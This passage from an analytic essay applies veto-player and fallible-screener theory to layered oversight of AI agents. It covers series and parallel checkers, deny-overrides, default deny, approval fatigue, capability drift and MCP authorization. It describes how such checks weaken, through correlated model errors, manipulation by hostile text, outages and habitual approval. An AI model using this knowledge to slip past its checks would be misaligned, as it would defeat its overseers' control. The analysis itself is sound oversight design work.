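The earlier example shows how much freedom this can give a court. The platform, developer and government had ideal points of 30, 40 and 70, and no rule from 30 to 70 could change once in force. Suppose their standard tells agents not to share "sensitive" information without approval, and a court has to decide what that covers. If the court's reading is as strict as a rule at 65, the platform and the developer will want to loosen it, but the government will refuse. If the reading is as loose as a rule at 35, the developer and the government will want to tighten it, but the platform will refuse. The three would agree to overrule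 the court only if its reading fell outside the range from 30 to 70. If the developer alone made the rules, it could overrule any reading other than 40.

Tsebelis credits the US Supreme Court with the most important political changes in America since the Second World War, including school desegregation and women's reproductive rights. In his view, the court could step in because large decisions are hard to make in a system with so many veto players. But those rulings interpreted the Constitution, so ordinary legislation could not have reversed them anyway.

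His other example is the European Court of Justice. From the 1960s until the mid-1980s, European legislation needed the agreement of every member government, and little of importance passed. The court issued its most important rulings in this period and did much to advance integration. After qualified majorities replaced unanimity for many decisions, the court's role declined. Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett also found that the court became less activist after the change.

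The timing fits, but the European case is also ambiguous. Some of the court's boldest rulings interpreted the European treaties, which governments could amend only unanimously both before and after the reform. Easier legislation therefore cannot explain a decline in such rulings. But it could explain why the court had less need to step in, since governments were now passing laws themselves.

Officials can gain in the same way by playing the politicians who oversee them against one another. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell expect the opposite in presidential systems, where politicians who fear losing power write detailed procedures to bind later officials. Tsebelis thinks both can happen, because veto players who agree on the details will write them into the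 law, while those who disagree will settle for vague wording that leaves officials more discretion.

Vague or outdated rules for AI agents would presumably give discretion to whoever applies them. Some would be familiar interpreters, such as judges who apply older statutes to agents or European Commission officials who write guidance, but others would be engineers. If a standard requires approval for "medical information", somebody at the software maker has to decide whether a letter that mentions a sore wrist qualifies, and the filter they write may handle thousands of letters before the standards body next meets. A court has to give reasons in public and has no stake in the product, whereas the engineer's employer may prefer a loose reading because customers dislike interruptions. People outside the company may not know which reading it chose.

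### From parliaments to layers of oversight

The statistical evidence is harder to apply to AI oversight than the geometric argument is, because it comes from systems where researchers can usually name the veto players. Tsebelis describes the structure of veto players in these systems as relatively stable, with Britain always having one and the United States always having three.

This stability has limits even in national politics. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, shows how quickly the balance of votes in Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, changed under the coalition that took office in 1998. State governments appoint its members, and the coalition began with 35 of the 69 votes. It lost that majority within five months and had 16 votes by April 2002. For much of the time neither side had a majority, and state governments that could not agree among themselves abstained,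 which had the same effect as voting no. Only about half of all laws needed the Bundesrat's consent, so federal governments learned to split their bills and send it only the parts it could block.

The layers above an AI agent can change faster than a government's veto players. The insurer can switch to another model or drop the translation service without waiting for an election, and each switch changes whose consent it needs. A count of veto players would therefore have to cover one decision at one time. Similarly, Tsebelis recommends that analysts studying a policy area with its own institutions, such as American monetary policy, count the players in that area and ignore the country's general structure.

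Preferences are even harder to measure. Angelova and colleagues placed parties on a left–right scale using a database of coded election manifestos, which exist for every party and every election. Technology companies publish policies and lobbying positions, but not on a common set of questions or at regular intervals. An analyst may learn that a software maker opposes a confirmation box only when it declines to add one. Explaining the missing box by a preference inferred from that refusal would be the circular reasoning that Ganghof warns against.

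## When can one layer stop an agent from doing something new?

One layer can stop an agent from doing something new if the action cannot go ahead without that layer's approval. Whether a layer should have that power depends partly on how often it judges wrongly. Tsebelis's theory mostly leaves out such errors, because his veto players know what they want and disagree only about which rule is best. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, instead assume that all decision-makers make mistakes, and ask how different organisations combine those mistakes.

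In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a product idea that one firm turns down may still succeed at another. The screeners in a hierarchy are like parts of an electrical circuit connected in series, and those in a polyarchy are like parts connected in parallel. A hierarchy rejects more of the good projects, while a polyarchy accepts more of the bad ones. This holds however one defines good and bad, unless the screeners are always right or always wrong.

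### Three checks on one letter

Suppose each of n checkers independently approves a certain kind of action with probability p. In series, the action goes ahead with probability pⁿ. In parallel, it is blocked only if every checker refuses, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The insurer's claims agent might face three checks before it sends a letter to the translation service: a filter in the agent software, the insurer's own data-protection tool and an employee. Suppose each check lets through 20 per cent of harmful letters and 90 per cent of useful ones. These rates are invented, and real checks would differ from one another.

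| Arrangement | Harmful letters sent | Useful letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 90% |
| Three in series (all must approve) | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Three in parallel (one approval is enough) | 48.8% | 99.9% |

In series, the three checks let through one harmful letter in 125 but block more than a quarter of the useful ones. In parallel, they almost never block a useful letter, but they let through nearly half of the harmful ones, more than twice as many as a single check would. Adding a check can therefore make the system safer or less safe, depending on how the designer combines the results.

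The two-of-three rule does better than a single checker on both counts. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies rules of this kind, under which at least k of n members must approve. It finds that a committee should require more than a simple majority if a random project would lose money and if members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The checkers in the example meet the second condition, since they approve 20 per cent of harmful letters and reject 10 per cent of good ones. Whether a random letter does more harm than good depends on how many letters are harmful and how much damage they do.

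### How many checks are worth having?

Suppose the agent tries to send 10,000 letters, of which 100 are harmful. A single checker stops 80 of the harmful letters and mistakenly refuses 990 useful ones. A second checker in series stops 16 more harmful letters and refuses another 891 useful ones. It is worth adding only if the harm from a harmful letter is more than about 56 times the benefit of a useful one. A third checker stops about three more harmful letters and refuses another 802 useful ones, which raises the threshold to about 250 times.

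Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give the general condition for two checkers. The two arrangements differ only when the checkers disagree, since a split decision means no in series and yes in parallel. Series is better if actions that split the checkers do more harm than good on average, that is, if

(1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂) > αx₁p₁(1 − p₁),

where α is the share of useful actions, x₁ is the gain from a useful one, x₂ is the loss from a harmful one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a checker passes each.

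In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring parallel approval were more plausible, but they were considering economies choosing among investment projects. The balance could easily be different for an agent. Sending a stranger's medical history to the wrong company may well be 56 times as bad as sending a useful letter is good, particularly as nobody can take it back. The ratio is probably lower for a draft that never leaves the insurer's system, so one check may be enough for drafting. This difference is a numerical reason to treat irreversible actions more strictly, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

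Designers can also mix the two arrangements. If there are m groups of n checkers, all the checkers in a group must approve, and approval by any one group is enough, an action goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. An appeal works roughly like this, with a second panel rehearing whatever the first refused. Two groups of three would let through 1.6 per cent of harmful letters and 92.7 per cent of useful ones, better than a single checker on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could get as close to perfect decisions as it liked by repeating this construction, even with quite poor checkers, provided they do better than chance. The only limit in their model is the cost of the checking.

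### Checkers that make the same mistakes

These results hold only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, 20 per cent of harmful letters and 90 per cent of useful ones get out, the same as with one checker, whether the checkers are in series or in parallel. An insurer with checkers in series that tracked only complaints about refusals might see this as an improvement, because the checkers would refuse 10 per cent of useful letters instead of 27 per cent.

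Even a little overlap between the verdicts of checkers in series lets more harmful letters through. If the three checkers shared a verdict on one harmful letter in ten and judged the rest independently, they would let through 2.7 per cent of harmful letters, more than three times the original 0.8 per cent.

Overlap seems likely when the same language model does all the checking. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes four layers of rules for an agent: global, workflow-specific, agent-specific and situational. An action must satisfy all four at once, as in approval in series, but the agent's own language model judges compliance with every layer. If it misunderstands what a letter contains, it may misapply all four. Bandara and colleagues argue that agents comply more robustly when they reason about rules themselves than when an outside filter enforces them. They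 concede that the model may reach different verdicts on the same question and that hostile text can manipulate it.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each action and checks it against rules in a separate logic engine. The language model has no part in the decision, so a confused model's reasoning cannot change the result, though the engine can still be wrong if someone wrote a bad rule or mislabelled the data. Using one check of each kind probably gives more independence than using two of the same kind.

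Human checkers can also become less independent of the other layers. Sah and Stiglitz hold each checker's error rate fixed, but acknowledge that the way an organisation works may affect it. An employee who knows that two filters have already passed a letter may read it less carefully than they would without those filters.

### When the proposal is a new limit

The same arithmetic applies when layers must approve a new limit on agents rather than an agent's action. Suppose a ban on sending medical data needs the consent of five layers: the developer, the software maker, the insurer, the translation service and a regulator. If each agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the probability that they adopt the ban is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even though each layer is likely to support it. If any one layer could impose the ban alone, the probability would be over 99.9 per cent.

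If every layer must consent, any one of them can block a new limit on an agent, just as it can block a risky action. People who want several layers to approve an agent's actions should therefore be wary of requiring the same layers to approve changes to the rules.

The figure of 33 per cent depends on why layers refuse. In Sah and Stiglitz's committees, members have the same goals and differ only in judgement. If layers work this way, each one wrongly rejects a good limit one time in five, and the limit's supporters can try again with better evidence. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of adoption to about 70 per cent. In Tsebelis's theory, a layer refuses because it prefers the current rule, so asking again would not help.

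The figure also changes when layers share interests. If the five layers always voted the same way, they would adopt the ban 80 per cent of the time, just as one layer would, because the other four would in effect be absorbed.

### Who may tighten and who may loosen?

Tightening a rule can require different consent from loosening it. In the earlier example, the platform wanted a rule of 30, the developer 40 and the government 70, where higher numbers mean stricter rules. Suppose the rule is now 50, and each layer moves it towards its own ideal point whenever it can, without planning ahead.

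| | Any layer may loosen | All must agree to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Any layer may tighten** | Swings between 30 and 70 | Becomes stricter: rises to 70 and stays |
| **All must agree to tighten** | Becomes more permissive: falls to 30 and stays | Stays at 50 |

If any layer may tighten the rule but all must agree to loosen it, the government raises the rule to 70 and then refuses to lower it. The rule ends up wherever the strictest layer wants it, so it would go to 100 if that layer wanted no agents at all. This arrangement gives a single layer the most power to stop a risky expansion, but it also makes that layer's mistakes hard to correct.

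In the reverse arrangement, the most permissive layer sets the rule. The platform lowers it to 30, and the other layers cannot raise it again without the platform's consent. Adding layers makes this less safe, because each new layer might be more permissive than the last and none can tighten the rule alone.

When all layers must agree to any change, as in Tsebelis's theory, the rule stays at 50 because 50 is already in the core. When any layer may change the rule in either direction, the latest change applies, so a strict layer can impose a limit quickly, but another layer may soon loosen it.

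The table assumes that every layer has the legal right to make the changes it describes. A higher-level law can remove that right, for instance by forbidding states from setting stricter rules.

### How agent software combines refusals

In software, each layer can keep its own rule, and the software then has to combine them. Under deny-overrides, a single refusal blocks an action, so with separate rules at 30, 40 and 70, the agent could do only what the rule at 70 allows. Any layer can tighten the combined rule by adding a refusal, but the agent regains a permission only when every layer that refuses it agrees to allow it. Deny-overrides therefore produces the stricter-over-time cell of the table without negotiation. But a layer can block actions this way only if it can get its refusal into the software, which a regulator usually cannot do without the software maker or the insurer.

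Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out 30 decisions that makers of agent software face and turns each into a testable requirement. One requirement is that no later layer may turn a refusal into permission, which is in substance a deny-overrides rule. Crewroom, Joshi's own program, met this requirement but failed a related one, that the software settle refusals before it considers the user's chosen mode, any add-ons or an approval request. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14, with five untested. This is one builder's assessment of one program, but it suggests that companies should test whether a refusal is final rather than rely on a policy document that says so.

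Deny-overrides settles conflicts between rules, but usually no rule applies when an agent tries something new. The outcome then depends on the default. Under default deny, the software refuses anything that no rule permits. AgenticRei works this way, and it also refuses if the rule engine crashes or takes too long. If the insurer's agent found a new translation service last night, default deny would stop the agent from using it this morning, even though nobody at the insurer had heard of it. Under a permissive default, somebody would have to notice the service and write a rule before the software would block it.

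Some systems fall between the two. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that can allow an action, refuse it or ask for confirmation. It first applies fixed safety refusals and, in read-only mode, refuses anything that could make changes. It then applies any restrictions for the current task, the rules of the company that runs it and, last, the remaining rules of the chosen mode. Within the company's rules the first match decides, so an earlier permission can override a later refusal. If no rule matches, the software asks for confirmation when the tool requires it and otherwise goes ahead. Agentao refuses tools it does not recognise, but it may allow a new use of a familiar tool that no one has decided to permit.

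A check can reliably stop an action only if every route to that action passes through it. For this reason, Agentao sends built-in tools, add-ons and outside services through the same permission check. The insurer also has to know which agents it has. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that anyone who can call an API can create an agent. Controls that cover only registered agents therefore reach only those whose owners cooperate by registering them.

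### Who may widen a permission?

Recent designs tend to let many parties narrow an agent's permissions but few widen them. The add-ons that Jin and colleagues describe can refuse an action, require confirmation for one the software would have allowed, or add restrictions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that delegate to other agents. Each delegation must be narrower than the one before, so a claims agent that may edit proposals but not budgets cannot give a helper access to the budgets. The paper also adds its agent rules to a company's existing access rules, and both sets must permit an action.

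Giving an agent new permissions usually requires a person's approval. In Joshi's catalogue, a project's files can restrict an agent at once, but they can grant it new permissions only after the user has chosen to trust the folder. When a user clicks "always allow", the software should save that choice somewhere the model cannot write. If nobody is present to answer a request, the software should refuse it immediately.

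AgenticRei makes an exception to deny-overrides. A company can ban the export of regulated data and also name an authority, such as its compliance office, whose signed credential overrides the ban. The system still refuses an agent with a credential from anyone else. This lets the company respond to a court order without lifting the ban for everyone, but it also lets the compliance office loosen the rule for those exports on its own. The prototype only simulates checking the credential's signature, so it has not yet been shown to reject forged credentials.

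Permissions can also widen without anyone clearly deciding to widen them. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff gradually relax confirmation requirements until a cautious pilot project has the powers of a high-risk system. They quote a description of the result: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Deny-overrides doesn't prevent this if the person responsible for a refusal gradually narrows it.

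### What refusals cost

The simplest drawback is that the agent leaves useful work undone. In the example, three checks in series block 27 per cent of useful letters. Default deny blocks every kind of action that nobody foresaw, good or bad, until someone writes a rule for it. Joshi accepts a similar drawback in saying that the software should ask the user about every command it cannot read exactly, including odd but harmless ones.

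Oswal and Cadeddu try to make use of these refusals. Their system blocks any action it has no definition for and shows an operator what kind of action the agent attempted. The operator can then define the action and write a policy for it. These additions reduce over-blocking over time, but only if the operator examines each request. Both authors work for Aurite AI, the company that built the system, and they report private pilots but give no measured outcomes.

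Refusals can also come from faults unrelated to risk. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their check delays every action and refuses actions during an outage. If the claimant in Lisbon needs approval for urgent treatment, a crashed permission server could hold up the translation as much as a ban would. If the check failed open, allowing actions during an outage, the letter would be sent, but so would harmful ones. The better choice again depends on which mistake does more damage, so an insurer might reasonably fail open for appointment reminders and closed for medical records.

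Changing the rules also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz note that more levels mean slower decisions, and that the delay depends on how members communicate. Five layers need five rounds if they take turns explaining their views to all the others at once, but 20 if each must explain its views to each of the others separately. This delays urgent fixes in both directions. If all layers must agree to tighten the rules, a newly discovered leak stays open until the slowest one answers. A badly worded ban likewise goes on blocking useful letters if all must agree to loosen the rules. One compromise would let any layer impose a temporary ban that lapses unless the others confirm it, although the ban would have to last long enough for them to meet.

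Checks that rely on people are also weaker because people may approve requests by habit. Joshi warns that a needlessly sensitive check "trains people to click yes" and reports that harmless requests push users towards a more permissive mode. The second claim rests on a single observation, and Joshi labels it as believed, not tested.

If the employee is the third checker in series, it is natural for them to start approving letters out of habit, because the first two checkers have already removed most of the harmful ones. Of the original 10,000 letters, about 8,023 reach the employee, and only four of those are harmful. It is hard to stay alert while reading 2,000 harmless letters for every harmful one. If the employee approves nine letters in ten without reading them and judges the rest as before, the system lets through 3.7 per cent of harmful letters, compared with 4 per cent without the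 employee. The third check then adds very little, though the approval log still shows a human decision on every letter.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened. In the example, the careful employee approves 90 per cent of requests, because nearly all are harmless and the employee passes most of those, while the careless one approves 99 per cent. A better test would be to slip in some harmful requests under safe conditions and count how many the employee refuses. The insurer could also send the employee fewer requests, such as only those for letters with medical details. Joshi suggests putting the software's own warning above the model's description of its proposed action, and allowing one-tap approval only for requests that the software hasn't flagged.

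### Should researchers have a binding veto?

Sahoo and colleagues want to give research institutions a power of refusal that others cannot override by ignoring it. They argue that existing ethics reviews produce much knowledge about military uses of AI but give nobody the authority to act on it. Responsibility is spread so widely that everyone can blame someone else. An institution that turns down military funding also loses out to those that accept it, and people can complete an ethics form instead of changing the decision.

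The researchers' veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. It would apply only to risks defined in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers would share the veto with other members of a committee. A sample university committee has three faculty researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Blocking a transfer takes five of the eight votes, so the three researchers would need two more. The committee has 30 days to decide, publishes its decisions and reviews each veto every year. Researchers can appeal to a separate board.

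If each member independently recognised a harmful transfer with probability 0.8 and wrongly objected to a useful one with probability 0.1, the committee would block 94 per cent of harmful transfers and fewer than one useful transfer in 2,000. But its members come from different groups because they have different priorities, so four who favour military research could prevent every veto. The sample charter also doesn't require the university to wait while the committee deliberates, so a veto on day 30 would be of little use if the university had transferred the software on day three.

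The precedents Sahoo and colleagues offer are weaker than they suggest. They say the International Atomic Energy Agency embodies veto power, but also that it cannot impose sanctions itself and must refer violations to the UN Security Council, where powerful states can protect themselves and their allies. By the consent test, the agency is closer to an auditor. Ethics boards for medical research do have a veto, since a study that needs their approval cannot start without it. But the boards have no say over how others use the published findings, and the proposal is meant to control later use. Export licences do cover later use, but governments issue them, and governments are often the military customers.

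The harder problem is that a committee controls only its own institution. Its approval is in series with the other approvals a transfer needs within that university, but approval across universities is in parallel, because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. If five universities could supply much the same technology and each had a committee that let through 6 per cent of harmful transfers, the chance that at least one would approve a given harmful transfer would be about 27 per cent. If a sixth university had no committee, the other five committees might make little difference. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that less restrained competitors undercut those who refuse, and they say the rules should apply to everyone.

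Sahoo and colleagues' most promising way to establish veto committees is through research funding. American universities must have ethics boards for medical research if they want federal research money, and funders could require veto committees on the same terms. That would put the same check on every university that depends on the grants, without asking each one to volunteer. But the funders would have to agree. One funder they name is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which would have to impose a condition that could block the military uses it is paying for.

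## How does a permissive default become hard to reverse?

A permissive default becomes hard to reverse because people organise their work around it and then resist losing it. Its effect can also grow as the agents it covers become more capable, even if its wording stays the same. In the 0–100 example, the players' ideal points were fixed, but a rule that has been in force for a year can change what the players want.

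### Products built on a permission

Suppose again that the rule for claims agents stands at 20. The platform's ideal point is 30, the developer's is 40 and the government's is 70, so they could agree on anything up to 40. They put off the negotiation for a year. Meanwhile, the platform sells insurers a service that sends letters straight to translators, and the insurers cut the staff who used to handle the letters. A stricter rule would now disrupt a service its customers depend on, so the platform's ideal point falls to 22. The winset shrinks to between 20 and 24, even though the number of veto players is the same. If the platform's ideal point fell to 20, no change could pass.

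Businesses sometimes oppose a change and then defend it once they have adapted. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, describe this pattern in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the strongest defenders of the new policies. A comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), offers one explanation. Reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it rewards, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would once have rejected it.

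The same process can protect a strict rule. If the platform had started with a rule at 60, it might have sold insurers a service for checking letters and then had a reason to oppose loosening the rule. In AI, the process probably protects permissive defaults more often, because companies tend to release a new kind of product before anyone has written rules for it.

### Not knowing who will lose

People may also reject a change that would benefit most of them, because they can't tell in advance whether they will gain. In Fernandez and Rodrik's main example, scaled here to 100 people, 40 work in an industry that a reform is certain to help. The other 60 work in an industry where 20 people will gain and 40 will lose. Each gain or loss is 0.2, so the reform leaves 60 of the 100 people better off and produces a net gain of 4.

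If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 people in the second industry do not know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though no voter is irrational or unusually afraid of risk.

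Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In another example, 10 people are certain to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Once the reform passes, however, the 70 who lose find out and can vote to repeal it. When voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo overall.

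A trial period would not solve the problem in the first example if voters think ahead. The 60 people in the second industry would realise that a majority would vote to keep the reform after the trial, so they would reject the trial for the same reason as the reform. Someone who does not need their votes would have to start the trial. For a limit on claims agents, this might be an insurer that tries the limit on its own letters and publishes the results.

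These examples assume majority voting. When everyone must agree, uncertainty about who will lose can make a change easier. The reform in the second example would pass even if all 100 people had a veto, because all of them expect to gain. If the 70 losers knew who they were, any one of them could stop it. Companies negotiating a shared standard for agents may therefore find it easier to agree on a limit early, before each has worked out what it would lose.

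### The pull of the existing option

The psychological form of status quo bias can add to these effects. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked 188 students to imagine being a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. The students received the same information about how much water each side needed, but different figures for how much the previous commissioner had given the town.

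| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation the students chose |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the starting point moved the average choice by 47,000, a little under a quarter of that difference. The students had nothing at stake, and some may reasonably have thought that the previous commissioner knew something they did not. Other questions asked about investments, jobs and car colours. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from the pooled answers that if a quarter of people would choose an option when all four options are new, 38.5 per cent would choose it when it is already in place.

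In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with more than 600 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in the questions about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the one about car colours. They did not repeat the water question.

A bias of this size would matter most in the player who wants the least change. Suppose each player's ideal point moves a quarter of the way towards the current rule of 20, roughly as in the water experiment. The government's ideal point falls from 70 to 57.5, which doesn't change what can pass, but the platform's falls from 30 to 27.5, which lowers the strictest possible rule from 40 to 35. This is only an illustration. The bias could be weaker in a company with lawyers and a budget, which may weigh its options more carefully than a student answering a questionnaire, but it could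 also be stronger, because the company may be more attached to a rule that its own managers chose.

### Why today's agreement affects tomorrow's

Negotiators can have a good reason to refuse a change they want today if they expect trouble undoing it. Suppose a popular translation service starts leaking letters. A ban on sending medical data would be worth 2 to the platform in the first month, because it would avoid lawsuits. After that, once the service had fixed the leak, the ban would cost the platform 1 a month in lost business. The platform gains overall only if the ban lasts less than three months. If it expects the government to veto lifting the ban, it will vote against the ban now, even though both the platform and the government want one this month.

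The government can make the same calculation about lifting an old ban. If it expects the platform to refuse any new ban, it may keep the old one after the danger has passed. Each side's refusals make the current rule last longer, which gives the other side more reason to refuse.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, analyse bargaining of this kind, in which circumstances change and each agreement stays in force until the players replace it. They find that players disagree more often than they would if the status quo did not depend on their previous agreement. Under some conditions, players who care enough about the future never agree, even if their preferences are very similar.

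Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in a working paper with the same title, show that requiring more consent makes this worse. More players have to agree to a change, and those whose votes decide the outcome become more reluctant to agree because they expect any rule to last longer. In their model, the effect disappears under simple majority voting because the middle voter can always change the rule back later. Tsebelis's basic model leaves out this added reluctance because its players compare a proposal only with the current rule.

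The working paper also questions whether rules should be easier to tighten than to loosen. Dziuda and Loeper discuss American budget rules that require a simple majority in the Senate to reduce the deficit but 60 per cent to increase it. Senators may refuse a spending cut they favour now because they know how hard it would be to reverse. Similarly, if a standards body needed five of nine votes to tighten a rule but eight to loosen it, a member might vote against a limit that they would have accepted if it lasted only six months. A layer that can tighten a rule on its own does not face this problem, because it needs nobody else's vote.

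These effects may be particularly strong in AI. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), an extension of the same approach, finds that strategic disagreement grows when decisions require more consensus and when the policy environment is more changeable. AI agents change quickly, so negotiators have reason to expect to want a different rule soon.

Fear that a limit will become permanent can also affect which kind of limit the players choose. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) argues that veto players who disagree about when to start or end an intervention may prefer an inefficient one because it is inefficient. A plausible reason is that everyone will want to remove it later. The platform might accept a rule that an employee must retype every letter, but refuse an efficient filter that the government would want to keep permanently.

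A rule can become fixed even when players can keep renegotiating it. In the model in Anesi and Duggan (2015), *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, bargaining eventually settles on one option and stays there if at least one player has a veto. Without a veto, it may never settle, as in their example of three players who decide by majority and cycle through three options forever. The option that lasts could be strict or permissive. The model also assumes that preferences never change, so a serious accident could reopen the matter.

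### An old permission and more capable agents

A rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. Political scientists call this policy drift. Jacob Hacker used the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) to explain how American social programmes came to cover a smaller share of the risks people faced, even though opponents had mostly failed to cut the programmes. As new risks appeared, opponents could leave people unprotected against them by blocking updates.

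A permission for AI agents can also drift in the other direction and allow more each year. Suppose the insurer lets its agent finish any claims task without approval. When the insurer wrote the rule, the agent could reliably handle tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, then after a year the same permission covers tasks that take a skilled person four hours. To complete one, the agent may contact several outside services and make many decisions that no employee sees.

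The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of task leading models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about sevenfold in a year. The estimate uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a 50 per cent success rate, found that task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate, task length would grow about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold.

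METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are mostly technical, such as programming, so progress on insurance claims may be faster or slower. Even the slowest of these rates would change what a permission allows in practice within a couple of years.

Whether veto players respond to changed conditions depends on who is worse off. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, distinguish drift, which benefits some people at others' expense, from policy decay, which makes everyone worse off. Inflation erodes a minimum wage fixed in dollars, so workers lose what employers gain, and employers' representatives have no reason to agree to a correction. When cars spread in the early twentieth century, however, the old traffic rules led to so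 many deaths that everyone wanted new ones, even though drivers and pedestrians disagreed about what the new rules should be.

A rule that is otherwise stuck can become possible to change as it grows outdated. Suppose the original three players are stuck at 35 because the platform, at 30, refuses any tightening. The rule then becomes so outdated that, for each player, it is as bad as an up-to-date rule 10 points further from that player's ideal point. For the platform, this raises the effective distance from five points to 15, so it would accept an updated rule as high as 45. All three players would accept any updated rule between 25 and 45.

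The agenda setter benefits most from this. If the government drafts the update, it proposes a rule just under 45, but the platform would propose 30, which is looser than the existing rule. So even when everyone agrees that a rule needs repair, the repair may not make it stricter.

In Callander and Martin's model, players repair decay at once if they all see it. If one player notices it before the others, they may reject deals and let the problem build up, especially when it grows slowly. They respond quickly to sudden crises. A company that runs agents can see their behavior in its logs long before a regulator can, so a permission that becomes slightly riskier each month could go uncorrected for some time. A large leak would probably get a faster response than a hundred small ones.

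Political competition can delay fixing a rule even when everyone sees the problem. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, note that twentieth-century copyright laws are poorly suited to the training of language models. In their model, voters blame whoever is in power for an outdated rule, so the opposition may block an improvement it would otherwise like. Their example is a 2024 border security bill that made large concessions to Republicans. Most Republican senators voted against it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden win the election.

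### Chemicals already on the market

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how long a permissive default can last. The Act required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. But it let them keep making the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market without showing that they were safe. To restrict one of these, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome way to address that risk.

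In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to phase out nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule, finding that the EPA had not adequately considered less burdensome alternatives. The court left the ban on new uses of asbestos in place, but companies could go on selling many existing products.

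The EPA banned no other existing chemical under this power for the next 25 years. As in Tsebelis's account of courts, the court's reading of the Act stood until the veto players agreed on a new law. The manufacturers also had an advantage that the number of veto players does not capture, because the regulator had to prove its case while existing products stayed on sale.

Congress finally reformed the Act in 2016, with support from both parties and the chemical industry. Several states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and the reform gave companies some protection from differing state rules in return for stronger federal powers. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines for the EPA to review existing chemicals. It also required the EPA to rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company could start making it.

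In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to replace their equipment. Industry groups challenged the rule in the same appeals court that had struck down the 1989 rule. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July and left the rule in force. Some plants could still be using asbestos in 2036, almost half a century after the EPA first tried to end its use.

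Asbestos use fell steeply while it was still legal, largely because of lawsuits and health concerns, and the permission long outlasted most of the industry that relied on it. A permissive rule for AI agents could similarly matter less than it seems if insurers or courts made risky uses expensive, although people would first have to suffer harm and trace it to an agent.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

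The Model Context Protocol is a more recent case, and its rules changed much faster. Its first specification, in November 2024, did not include authorization, the step in which a server checks whether a program may use a tool or see some data. The specification recommended that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce such principles.

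The March 2025 revision added authorization but made it optional. It is based on OAuth, a common standard that lets one program use an account on another without knowing the password. A June 2025 revision tightened the requirements for those who use authorization. A client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for a different one. This makes it harder for a malicious server to reuse a token it has received.

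The November 2025 revision kept authorization optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the standard if they use authorization, while programs running on the user's own computer should get their credentials from that computer. The insurer could therefore connect its agent to a translation service that requires no authorization and still comply with the protocol.

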